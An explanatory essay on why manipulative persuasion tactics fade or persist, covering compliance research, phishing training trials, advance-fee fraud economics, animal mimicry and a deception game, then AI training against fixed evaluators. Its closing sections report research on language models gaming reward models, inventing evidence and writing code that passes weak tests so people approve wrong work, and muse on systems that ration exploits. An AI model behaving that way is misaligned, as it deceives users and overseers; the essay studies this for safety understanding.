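Some 45 years later, Oliver Genschow and his colleagues put the same questions to 410 people at the University of Cologne. They reported the results in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*. In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say they were astonished to find almost exactly the same pattern. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists no other replication of the 1975 study.

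The result is good evidence that the technique still works after 45 years, but it doesn't show whether the technique weakens as it becomes common. Psychologists and salespeople know it well, but a passer-by in Cologne has probably seldom heard a stranger ask for two years of unpaid work. To learn whether the technique loses power with repetition, researchers would have to try it on the same people many times. According to the Harvard article, the technique should weaken if people detect it.

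The tactic is hard to detect, however, because honest people also bargain by making a large request and then a smaller one. Someone who agrees to the zoo trip never finds out whether the first request was serious. Even a person who suspects a trick may find it awkward to refuse twice.

The technique may also achieve less than it seems to. According to the University at Buffalo, a meta-analysis of the first 35 years of research on it, by Thomas Feeley and two colleagues, found that it makes people more likely to agree to a request but has no statistically significant effect on whether they do what they agreed to. A charity that counted promises instead of donations could therefore overestimate how well the technique works. Shoppers who bought in a hurry and then returned the goods gave retailers the same misleading impression.

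### Phishing training that barely helps

The largest experiments on workplace phishing training have found almost no benefit, even though training should work well if recognizing a tactic leads people to resist it. Employees see examples of phishing, learn how to spot it, and often find out at once when they have fallen for a test.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one fake email a month. In four of the five groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. Those in the fifth group saw only an error message. The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the untrained group.

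The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Employees missed much of the monthly training, though. Only people who clicked saw the training page, and over half of their visits to it lasted 10 seconds or less. Employees completed 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but didn't finish. The lesson may have worked, or careful people may be more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid suspicious links. Finishing a lesson that consisted of a page of text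 was not linked to a lower failure rate.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the results in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), because the training was compulsory and came before the test. At an American financial technology company, 12,049 employees completed a course of videos with a quiz, and about half of them also did interactive exercises. Another 462 were not trained until after the experiment. Once the first group had finished the course, everyone received one simulated phishing attack. About 10.5 percent of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained ones. With so few untrained employees, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 1.7 points found at the hospital, but a large benefit is unlikely.

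These experiments are strong evidence against relying on training, but weaker evidence that a familiar tactic keeps working, because phishing covers many tactics. An email that threatens to close an account and one about vacation rules share little except their purpose. In the hospital, 3.4 percent of untrained employees clicked on a warning about their login account, compared with about 1.1 percent of trained ones, while about 31 percent of each group clicked on the vacation email. Perhaps the training helped people recognise a typical scam but not one that looked like ordinary office mail. However, trained employees clicked on the email about Outlook passwords about as often as untrained ones, which doesn't fit this explanation.

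Rozema and Davis graded their emails on a scale from NIST, the American standards agency, based on how many visible errors an email contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's normal work. Employees clicked on 7 percent of the emails rated easy to spot and 15 percent of those rated hard. A hard email has few errors and resembles messages that employees need to read. An employee who ignored every email about vacation policy would avoid the fake one but also miss real changes to the policy.

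A few people who recognise a deceptive email can still protect the rest. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 of the emails that some employees had clicked on and others had reported to the security team. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click. If the team can remove such an email from every inbox quickly enough, the attack fails even though many employees would have fallen for it. A tactic can therefore lose much of its power over an organisation even if employees remain about as easy to fool as before.

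### Old frauds and new victims

In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a much larger one, which never arrives. In the nineteenth century, the request often came in a letter from a supposed prisoner in Spain who needed help to recover a hidden fortune. Later it came from a supposed Nigerian official with millions of dollars to move abroad. The details have changed, but the tactic has survived generations of warnings.

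A well-known fraud can keep working partly because the population keeps changing. Suppose that each year, newcomers who have never heard of the fraud replace 2 percent of people, and each person who doesn't know about it has an 18 percent chance of learning about it. The share who don't know will settle at about 10 percent. If the fraud becomes so common that the yearly chance of learning rises to 50 percent, the share falls to about 4 percent, but it never reaches zero, however long the fraud has been around.

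Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research gave another reason in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes weeks of work. A more believable story would get more replies, since so many people recognise the Nigerian one, but most of the people who replied would become suspicious before they paid. An absurd story discourages those people from replying at all.

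With invented numbers, suppose a scammer sends a million emails, earns £2,000 from each victim who pays, and spends £25 worth of time on each person who replies:

| Story | Replies | Victims who pay | Income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 10 | £20,000 | £25,000 | −£5,000 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | £10,000 | £1,250 | £8,750 |

The absurd story yields half as many victims as a more believable one, but it makes money because one in ten people who reply to it pay, compared with one in a hundred for the believable story.

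This fraud could therefore have lasted so long even after losing a great deal of its power as it became common. Nearly everyone who receives the email ignores it, and in Herley's account the scammer benefits from that. The scammer needs only the few who don't recognise the story, much as the slot machines in Doctorow's column depend on the few gamblers who never tire of them. In the example, the fraud succeeds with one recipient in 200,000. It would stop being profitable if each email cost even a penny to send, or if 350 people replied just to waste the scammer's time.

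### What makes a tactic wear out

The tactics that fade seem to differ from those that last in four ways. They have a recognizable feature, so people can tell when they have met the tactic before. People get feedback soon enough to connect it with the tactic. Refusing is easy, so people who have become suspicious can act on it. And no honest message looks the same, so people can ignore every message of that kind without losing anything useful.

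| Tactic | Visible mark? | Feedback? | Cheap refusal? | No honest message like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee letter | Yes | Yes, after paying | Yes | Almost none |
| Online countdown clock that restarts | Yes | Yes, for those who return | Yes | Some real deadlines |
| Flattery from a chatbot | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, but unpleasant | Deserved praise |
| Oversized first request | Hardly | Rarely | Awkward | Honest bargaining |
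| Fake email about vacation policy | Hardly | Sometimes | Not if it is real | Real office mail |

The top two tactics come closest to meeting all four conditions. Most people ignore the first, and experiments no longer find that the second makes people more likely to buy. The other tactics meet fewer conditions, and the evidence that they lose power is weak or absent.

Of the four conditions, feedback has the best support, because researchers have randomly given it to some people and withheld it from others, as in the experiments on AI advisers. The role of honest messages follows from calculating when trust is worthwhile, and the protection that harmless mimics get from coral snakes fits the prediction. The case for easy refusal rests more on comparisons, such as the one between online shoppers and customers in a shop. Researchers have not varied all four conditions in a single experiment,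 so nobody knows whether one missing condition is enough to keep a tactic working.

Kmart's flashing blue light drew shoppers to discounts for decades, even though the tactic was obvious. Shoppers could easily ignore the light, and those who hurried over could see at the till whether they had saved money. Because the discounts were real, they mostly learned that hurrying was worthwhile.

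## Keeping a tactic rare by varying it or saving it

People learn to ignore a tactic if they can recognise it and soon find out that it misled them. A sender can make this learning harder by changing how the tactic looks, so that people seldom see the same form twice, or by being honest nearly all the time and deceiving only when the stakes are high. Either way, the tactic seems rare to the people it is used on, so it keeps much of the power it would otherwise lose by becoming common.

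### Cuckoos in two colours

A cuckoo can't change its feathers the way a drongo switches alarm calls, but female common cuckoos come in two colours, grey and a reddish brown that is rarer in Britain. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo chick throws out the host's eggs. Reed warblers defend their nests by mobbing, which means attacking nearby cuckoos singly or as a group. Grey cuckoos discourage these attacks by looking like sparrowhawks, which prey on warblers.

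In a 2012 study described by the University of Cambridge, Rose Thorogood and Nick Davies put model cuckoos near some warbler nests and watched how the neighbouring warblers behaved afterwards. Warblers that had seen their neighbours mob a cuckoo became more aggressive, but only towards cuckoos of the same colour. So as grey cuckoos become more common, warblers become alert to them, and brown cuckoos get past more easily.

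A second disguise helps little if the first barely works. Trnka and Grim (2013), in *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, showed stuffed birds to great reed warblers, a more aggressive host, and found that looking like a hawk gave cuckoos little protection.

Other animals apply what they learn more broadly than reed warblers do. *Unexpected colour pattern variation in mimetic frogs* explains that predators that learn to avoid one foul-tasting form may also avoid similar ones, perhaps because they go by a few main features. In the brightly coloured frogs it studied, head colour varied least and pattern varied most. These frogs benefit from being recognised, so they can vary only what predators ignore. A deceiver, by contrast, benefits from variation only if it changes the feature that receivers go by.

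### How far suspicion spreads

Applying a lesson about one thing to others like it is called *generalisation*. A simple formula shows why it matters so much. Suppose a share *p* of messages use some tactic, in *N* equally common variants. Let *g* be how far experience with one variant carries over to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Someone who meets a variant has seen that exact form in *p*/*N* of their messages. The other variants make up the rest of *p*, but count only in proportion to *g*. The tactic's *felt prevalence* is then

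*p*(1/*N* + *g*(1 − 1/*N*)).

This is an illustration and not a measured law. Real variants aren't equally common, and some resemble each other more than others do. If 20% of messages use the tactic, the formula gives:

| Number of variants | *g* = 0 | *g* = 0.1 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 3.8% | 11% | 20% |
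| 50 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 20% |

With 50 variants, a tactic found in a fifth of all messages feels as rare as one in 250 to people who don't generalise, but as common as one in ten to people who generalise halfway. Felt prevalence never falls below *g* times *p*, however many variants there are, so at *g* = 0.5 a sender gains almost nothing by going from 50 variants to 1,000.

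This suggests that teaching people the underlying tactic protects them more than teaching them examples. Someone who memorises 5 of 50 variants without generalising is prepared for only a tenth of the messages that use the tactic, while understanding that false urgency is meant to stop them from checking would give them some protection against all 50. But applying a general description is harder than recognising a copy, so the advantage depends on how well people can do it.

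People can also generalise too far. The volunteers who trained on many phishing emails became more suspicious of genuine ones too. Ideally, a lesson would raise *g* between variants of the tactic without making people doubt similar-looking honest messages, such as a real notice that a bill is due tomorrow.

### Why defences may never catch up

Receivers may never learn every variant of a tactic, and Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) used a simulation to show why in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*. In their game, an "actor" benefits from the effort a "reactor" makes, much as a male bird benefits when a female invests in breeding. If the reactor makes an effort of *x*, the actor gains *x* and the reactor gains *x* − *x*². The reactor does best at an effort of 0.5, where it gains 0.25. If the actor can get it to make an effort of 0.8, the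 actor gains 0.8 and the reactor only 0.16.

The simulation had 100 actors and 100 reactors, and players that gained more tended to leave more copies of themselves. Each actor had one of a fixed number of appearances, and each reactor had a separate response to each one. In each generation, random mutations changed about 1 percent of the players.

When only one appearance was possible, reactors stayed close to the optimal effort of 0.5. With two or more, the game never settled. Reactors generally made more effort than was good for them, and their effort rose with the number of possible appearances. The most common appearance changed roughly once every 70 to 250 generations.

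This happens because reactors gain nothing from a good defence against an appearance that no actor is using, so mutations can harmlessly weaken that defence. Eventually an actor happens to take on the appearance and gets a large effort from the reactors. That actor's descendants spread and the reactors evolve to respond less, but by then the reactors' defences against some other appearance have weakened. The actors aren't at their best either, since they usually don't have the most effective appearance available.

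Each response evolved separately in this simulation, so *g* was zero. Real animals have to generalise because they can't store a separate response to everything they might see. Enquist and colleagues point out that even 1,000 sensory receptors, each either on or off, could produce 2^1000 different patterns, while estimates of the human brain's storage capacity run from 2^33 to 2^52 bits. In experiments with tones, pigeons, goldfish and people all respond less the further a new tone is from the one they know.

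But generalisation doesn't always protect the receiver. Animals sometimes respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of something than to the real thing, so a new variant of a tactic can work better than the original.

Enquist and colleagues give three conditions for this kind of instability: there are many possible strategies, with new ones appearing occasionally; one player responds to what another does; and their interests conflict. Human persuasion often meets all three, and the researchers argue that people are especially exposed because new ideas appear much faster than genetic changes do. But people can also warn one another, which the simulated reactors couldn't do, so the simulation probably exaggerates human senders' advantage.

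### Saving a lie for an important moment

During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network. The Germans kept using the radios to send Moscow accurate and sometimes important information. They presumably hoped that Moscow would still trust the radios when a false message mattered most. The plan failed because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, warned Moscow.

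Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tell this story to introduce a laboratory game based on the tactic, played mostly by students in Paris. Each game paired a sender with a receiver for 20 rounds. In every round, a computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it to the sender, who either told the receiver the number or lied about it. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the computer's number. A receiver who heard "1" and thought there was a 30 percent chance of a lie did best to answer 0.7. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied.

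The fifth of the 20 rounds counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when receivers were wrong. They had to lie in about half of the rounds but could choose which ones. Receivers knew how many senders were machines and how often the human senders lied, but not how the human senders earned money.

The obvious way to deceive is to tell the truth four times, as a machine would, and lie in the fifth round. This works only while few people do it. If every human sender did it, a receiver who understood this would put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 80 percent and answer accordingly. The sender would earn only 20 points over the first five rounds, while one who lied in the first round instead would earn 300. If everyone reasoned perfectly, human senders would use the tactic about 15 percent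 of the time, and it would earn them no more points than the other tactics they used.

In fact, human senders waited until the fifth round to lie 27.5 percent of the time. In a group of 80 people and 20 honest machines, that would be 22 people, more than the number of machines. The tactic should have stopped giving an advantage at that rate, but senders who used it averaged 362 points over the first five rounds, compared with 297 for those who lied earlier.

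The tactic worked because most receivers kept trusting the sender. Of those who had heard four true messages, 59 percent followed the sender more and more closely through the fifth round. Only 24 percent grew more trusting at first and then became wary when the stakes rose. The wary receivers earned 701 points over the five rounds, and the trusting ones earned 627. The trusting receivers would have earned 675 if they had ignored every message and always answered 0.5.

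Ettinger and Jehiel think most receivers applied the human senders' overall lying rate to every round. Someone who lies at random half the time will tell the truth four times in a row only once in 16 tries, so 5 of 80 human senders would remain, along with 20 machines. If half of those 5 then lied, the chance of a lie in the fifth round would be only 10 percent. This calculation holds only if people don't choose when to lie.

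Feedback helped the deceivers here, although it protects people from many other tactics. Receivers found out at once whether each message was true, and seeing that four were true made the fifth more believable. A sender's good record is useful evidence only if the sender still has the same reasons to be honest.

Knowing the senders' motives helped receivers, but only with practice. In another version, Ettinger and Jehiel told receivers that human senders gained from receivers' mistakes. The tactic earned 386 points in the first two games, compared with 278 for other approaches, but fell to 285 in the last three. Receivers who didn't know the senders' motives didn't improve over the five games.

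The players did not always respond to prevalence as theory predicts. When only one sender in ten was a machine, deceivers had fewer honest senders to hide among, so the tactic should have become about half as common. But people used it 25 percent of the time, almost as often as before. When the game ended after the fifth round, they used it only 5 percent of the time, although theory predicted that the shorter game would make no difference. Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they can't explain this well.

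### How much language models vary

A language model can rewrite the same appeal for every recipient at almost no cost, so each person might see a unique version. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), large studies have found that tailoring messages to their readers adds little to a good general prompt. That finding is about how well a message suits its reader, though, and variety might still help a sender if it stopped people from recognising the tactic.

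By default, models give less varied answers than one might expect. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning almost identical. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the same company gave identical answers.

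Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. When two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 percent of cases. The models' answers did so two to three times as often even so. When the researchers asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so they might often choose it too. The researchers tried to collect human answers, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

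Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, avoided that problem by using 1,039 essays from *New York Times* debates that ended in 2018. They compared these with essays that five AI models wrote on the same 195 questions. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced essays in favor of keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility, a view that two of the nine human writers took. The gap may be smaller for ordinary people, because the newspaper invited its writers and probably wanted them to disagree.

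The same study gives the best indication of whether personalised persuasion would be varied. Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked it for an essay from that person's point of view. Among essays with the same main argument, only 18.4 percent of a model's supporting points were unique, compared with 41 percent for the human writers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system trained to learn about its users asked eight people with different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

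Training on human approval is one reason for this sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. As they report in *Verbalized Sampling*, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a model without this training would be more likely to write it. Among equally good answers, a model trained on such ratings should then give each one a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power

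*γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*,

where *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and *β* is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Any preference for typical text makes *γ* greater than 1, which makes common answers more common still. If *γ* were 5, for example, two equally good jokes that the original model told 60 and 40 percent of the time would end up at about 88 and 12 percent.

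Reward models seem to have a similar bias. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models and four other automatic evaluators, and all six tended to favour essays that shared their main argument with other essays.

Learning to imitate example answers can also reduce a model's variety, sometimes more than training on approval does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62 percent of its variety of meaning when it learned to imitate example answers, and another 4 percent in the preference training that followed. A version trained for ordinary chat lost 38 percent and then 23 percent. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept about 93 percent.

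Karouzos and colleagues also found that a model's wording can become more varied while its ideas become more alike. When the reasoning model wrote stories, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If persuasive messages follow the same pattern, a model may produce many variants of a few arguments without anyone intending it. Readers who look for telltale phrases would then be easier to fool than readers who recognize the repeated argument.

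*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that when groups of models simulated people's opinions, changing how the models interacted produced largely different sets of opinions. But it notes that the loss of variety compounds across providers, so hearing from several companies' models may not add much variety.

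Senders can also ask a model for variety. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, the most common idea came up less often, but the number of different ideas did not reliably increase. When Kim and colleagues asked for diverse essays, the main arguments varied much more, but a typical model still covered only about half of the main arguments that human writers had made.

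## Training an AI system against evaluators that do not change

A sender has a reason to vary a tactic, or to save it for important moments, only if overusing it hurts the sender. Overuse hurts human persuaders when their audience stops responding. It hurts an AI system in training only if the evaluator scores the tactic lower as it becomes more common, which a fixed evaluator never does.

### Two tactics and one evaluator

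Suppose a system can persuade people with either of two tactics, whose success rates here are invented. Tactic A, perhaps a false deadline, works on 80% of people while it is unknown. Its success rate is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, where *p* is its prevalence, so it works less often as it becomes more common. Tactic B, perhaps a plain description of the product, works on 50% of people however common it is.

A fixed evaluator keeps scoring tactic A at 80% and tactic B at 50% even when every message the system writes uses A, so training moves the system entirely to A. If the system then sends every message people receive, A works only 20% of the time, and the system would have done much better with B alone.

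A sender that counted the loss would use A more sparingly. If it writes every message and uses A for a share *q* of them, its average success is

*q*(0.8 − 0.6*q*) + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.3*q* − 0.6*q*².

This is highest when *q* is a quarter. A then works 65% of the time, and the average over all messages is about 54%.

Many small senders would reach a different outcome. Each writes so few messages that its choice hardly affects how common A is, so it uses A whenever A works better than B. When 40% of messages use A, it still works 56% of the time, so more senders adopt it. They stop only when half of all messages use A and it works no better than B. Every sender then averages a 50% success rate, the same as if A did not exist.

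The loss also depends on a sender's reach, the share of people's messages that it writes. A sender that writes a tenth of all messages can use A every time without pushing A's prevalence above 10%. It then averages 74%, and using A less often would not improve that, even if the sender took the whole loss into account. A sender with a reach of *r* does best by using A in 1/(4*r*) of its messages, or in all of them if *r* is a quarter or less.

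| Sender's reach | Success if it uses only A | Best share of A | Average success at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 100% | 74% |
| 25% | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 25% | 54% |

A fixed evaluator therefore gives a small sender the right answer, but it starts to mislead once the sender's reach exceeds a quarter. Above a half, the sender would do better never using A than always using it.

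The table assumes that nobody else uses A. If ten companies each write a tenth of all messages and train against similar fixed evaluators, all ten settle on A and each succeeds only 20% of the time. If each company counted the harm its use of A does to its own messages but ignored the harm to its rivals, about 45% of messages would use A, and the companies would succeed 51% of the time on average.

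Accounting for a tactic's loss of power would not make a sender honest. If A is an exploit, it deceives 20 people per 100 messages when every message uses it, about 16 when a single sender uses it in the proportion that benefits it most, and 25 when there are many small senders. A developer who built the loss into training would get a system that rations its exploits, as German counter-intelligence rationed its false messages to Moscow.

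Real training is less extreme than the example, because developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. If the original model used A and B equally often, the trained one uses A with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3/*β*)), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. This probability is 95% when *β* is 0.1 and 65% when it is 0.5. The penalty is based on the original model's behaviour and does not take into account how people respond.

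A frozen evaluator can also score a tactic too low. If its developers collected their data when 60% of messages used A, it would score A at 44%, and training would move the system entirely to B. A might then become more effective again as people encountered it less often, but the evaluator would still score it at 44%.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Machine learning has a general theory of this problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

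Let *θ* be a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) the data that the world produces once people use the model, and *E*(*θ*, *D*) the model's average error on data *D*. Once a *performatively stable* model is in use, no other model would have a lower average error on the resulting data. Its parameters *θ*ₛ minimise *E*(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ)), so retraining on fresh data would change nothing. A *performatively optimal* model minimises *E*(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)), where each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

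Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads rises with the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.1 points. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, even though heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable and this slightly outweighs the error in the forecast.

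In the two-tactic example, with one sender writing every message, the stable mix is half A. Both tactics then succeed 50% of the time, so retraining on fresh measurements changes nothing. The optimal mix is a quarter A, but A would then succeed 65% of the time, and retraining would increase its use until it worked no better than the other tactic. To find the optimal mix, the sender needs to know how much further use would weaken A, as well as how well A works now.

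The two mixes differ by only 4 points of average success here, but the gap can be larger. If B worked on 20% of people instead of 50%, the stable mix would average 20% success and the optimal mix 35%. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, make the same point in general terms and develop methods that search for the optimum directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

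Retraining may not even reach the stable mix. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches it if small changes in the model have only small effects on the data, and if the error is a smooth function that curves upwards strongly enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the example, a tactic's measured score doesn't depend on how much the retrained system will use it, so the best response to almost any measurement is to use one tactic for everything. After a period of B alone, the evaluator scores A at 80%, and the system switches entirely to A. A then scores 20%, and the system switches back to B. If people forget as quickly as they learn, the system alternates forever and averages 35%, which is worse than never using A.

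The penalty for drifting helps here by supplying some of the missing curvature. If every round starts again from the original model, retraining settles at half A with a *β* of 0.2, but with a *β* of 0.1 the share of A keeps swinging between about 7% and 93%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this field, describes similar penalties used to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. It also warns that retraining can end at different stable points depending on where it starts.

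Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI development as a whole in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Unlike frozen reward models and fixed benchmarks, people, institutions and other AI systems respond when a system improves. Trivedi and colleagues call a strategy "self-undermining" when exploiting a pattern makes others adapt until the pattern disappears, and they expect more capable systems to provoke stronger reactions.

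Trivedi and colleagues argue that a developer can't reliably predict those reactions and train for them, because nobody can observe how people respond to a widely used system before it is widely used, and people may also respond to the prediction. This argument is strong for new tactics but weaker for old ones such as countdown clocks, because researchers can already study people who have seen them for years. The paper includes no experiment, so it can't show how large the effect is.

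### Which evaluators can learn

Frozen reward models are the clearest case of an evaluator that can't learn, and their scores become less reliable during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that as a language model changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. The reward model is then least reliable on the kinds of answers it has to score most often.

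An AI judge, meaning a language model that developers ask to compare or grade answers, usually has no memory of earlier comparisons, so it can see the same trick repeatedly without becoming more suspicious. Its developers can, however, rewrite its instructions. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an AI model wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, and AI-simulated people rated how believable they were. Telling the writer about persuasion strategies made its claims more believable, but telling the raters about the strategies more than cancelled the gain. So developers can make an AI judge more suspicious almost instantly if someone has noticed the trick and can describe it.

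Human raters can in principle learn from experience, but many work on a project only briefly, and they may not pay close attention. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They noticed 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

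People who overlook a swap might also overlook the same compliment repeated across many answers. This is only indirect evidence, because remembering which of two unfamiliar texts one chose is a different task from recognising a repeated trick. Whether individual raters see a tactic often enough to adapt to it is still an open empirical question.

A reward model that developers retrain on new human choices becomes wary of a tactic only if the raters already have.

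Wang and colleagues train the reward model on its own scores to avoid paying for new human choices. Their method, SAVE, takes several answers to the same prompt, estimates the current language model's average score on that prompt, and sorts the answers by whether they score above or below that average. It then trains the reward model to separate the two groups more sharply. Wang and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy on six tests of reward models from 76.0 to 77.3 percent.

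The estimated average score rises as the language model improves, so a flattering answer no longer scores much above average once all the answers flatter. This looks a little like flattery losing power as it becomes common, but the reward model still scores flattering answers above plain ones. If an honest answer appeared among the flattering ones, the method would probably treat it as worse than average.

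*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a system that more closely resembles prevalence loss. PARED trains an evaluator to learn which combinations of a few features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, distinguish experts' answers from the model's. The evaluator gives higher scores to answers that more closely resemble the experts'. As the model changes, PARED retrains the evaluator on the model's latest answers.

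Suppose 10% of expert answers open with a compliment. If 10% of the model's answers do too, a perfectly fitted evaluator that sees equal numbers of expert and model answers would estimate a 50% chance that an answer opening with a compliment came from an expert. If the model starts to open 90% of its answers with compliments, the chance falls to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, and so does the evaluator's estimate. The compliment therefore scores lower as the model uses it more, which is negative frequency dependence within training.

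But the score depends on how often the experts use compliments, so this evaluator will steer the model towards the experts' habit even if the public has grown tired of it. It also can't detect a trick that doesn't change the features it measures. Despite the paper's title, the "experts" in Wiliński and colleagues' experiments were other AI models.

The researchers also kept a frozen version of the evaluator and found that a model could exploit it through answer length. Another AI model then compared the trained systems' answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, it chose the answers of a system that first imitated the examples and then trained with the updated evaluator 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for a system that only imitated the examples.

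| Evaluator | What changes its judgments | Could a tactic lose points by becoming common? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Nothing | No |
| AI judge | New instructions from developers | Only if a developer notices the tactic |
| Briefly employed rater | Experience | Perhaps |
| Reward model retrained on new human choices | Those choices | Only if the people choosing have become more sceptical |
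| Reward model retrained on its own scores | Its earlier scores | Only relative to the average answer |
| Evaluator trained alongside the model | Differences between the model's answers and the examples | Yes, if the model uses it more than the examples do |

### How models exploit fixed evaluators

A fixed evaluator does no harm if its judgments are right, but if it has a weakness, the AI system can learn to exploit it for as long as training continues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) offered what seemed to be strong evidence that this happens in ordinary training and that the resulting tricks also work on people.

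Researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the stories, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a reward model scored the argument. For the programs, the score depended on passing two simple tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People judged work the models produced before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

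Training made people approve the story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, and the programs 14 points more often, while the work became hardly any more correct. Before training, people accepted 41 to 47 percent of wrong story answers, depending on the reward model. Afterwards they accepted 65 to 70 percent. Some of the trained models invented evidence, and others wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see any question only once to keep the comparison fair, but this gave people less chance to learn.

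Later work has weakened the story result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. Under those conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check long documents either.

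The critics gave a newer model and the reward model the full stories and ran the training again. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and it no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as its reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming result therefore still stands, although the code also cut short many of the programming problems.

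The critics seem to be right about ordinary training, but their correction helps to explain when fixed evaluators fail. Their reward model was as fixed as the original, but it gave better results because it had access to the story, which made honesty the easiest way to score well. An evaluator that can check the facts may not need to learn to discount a tactic, because the tactic never raises the score.

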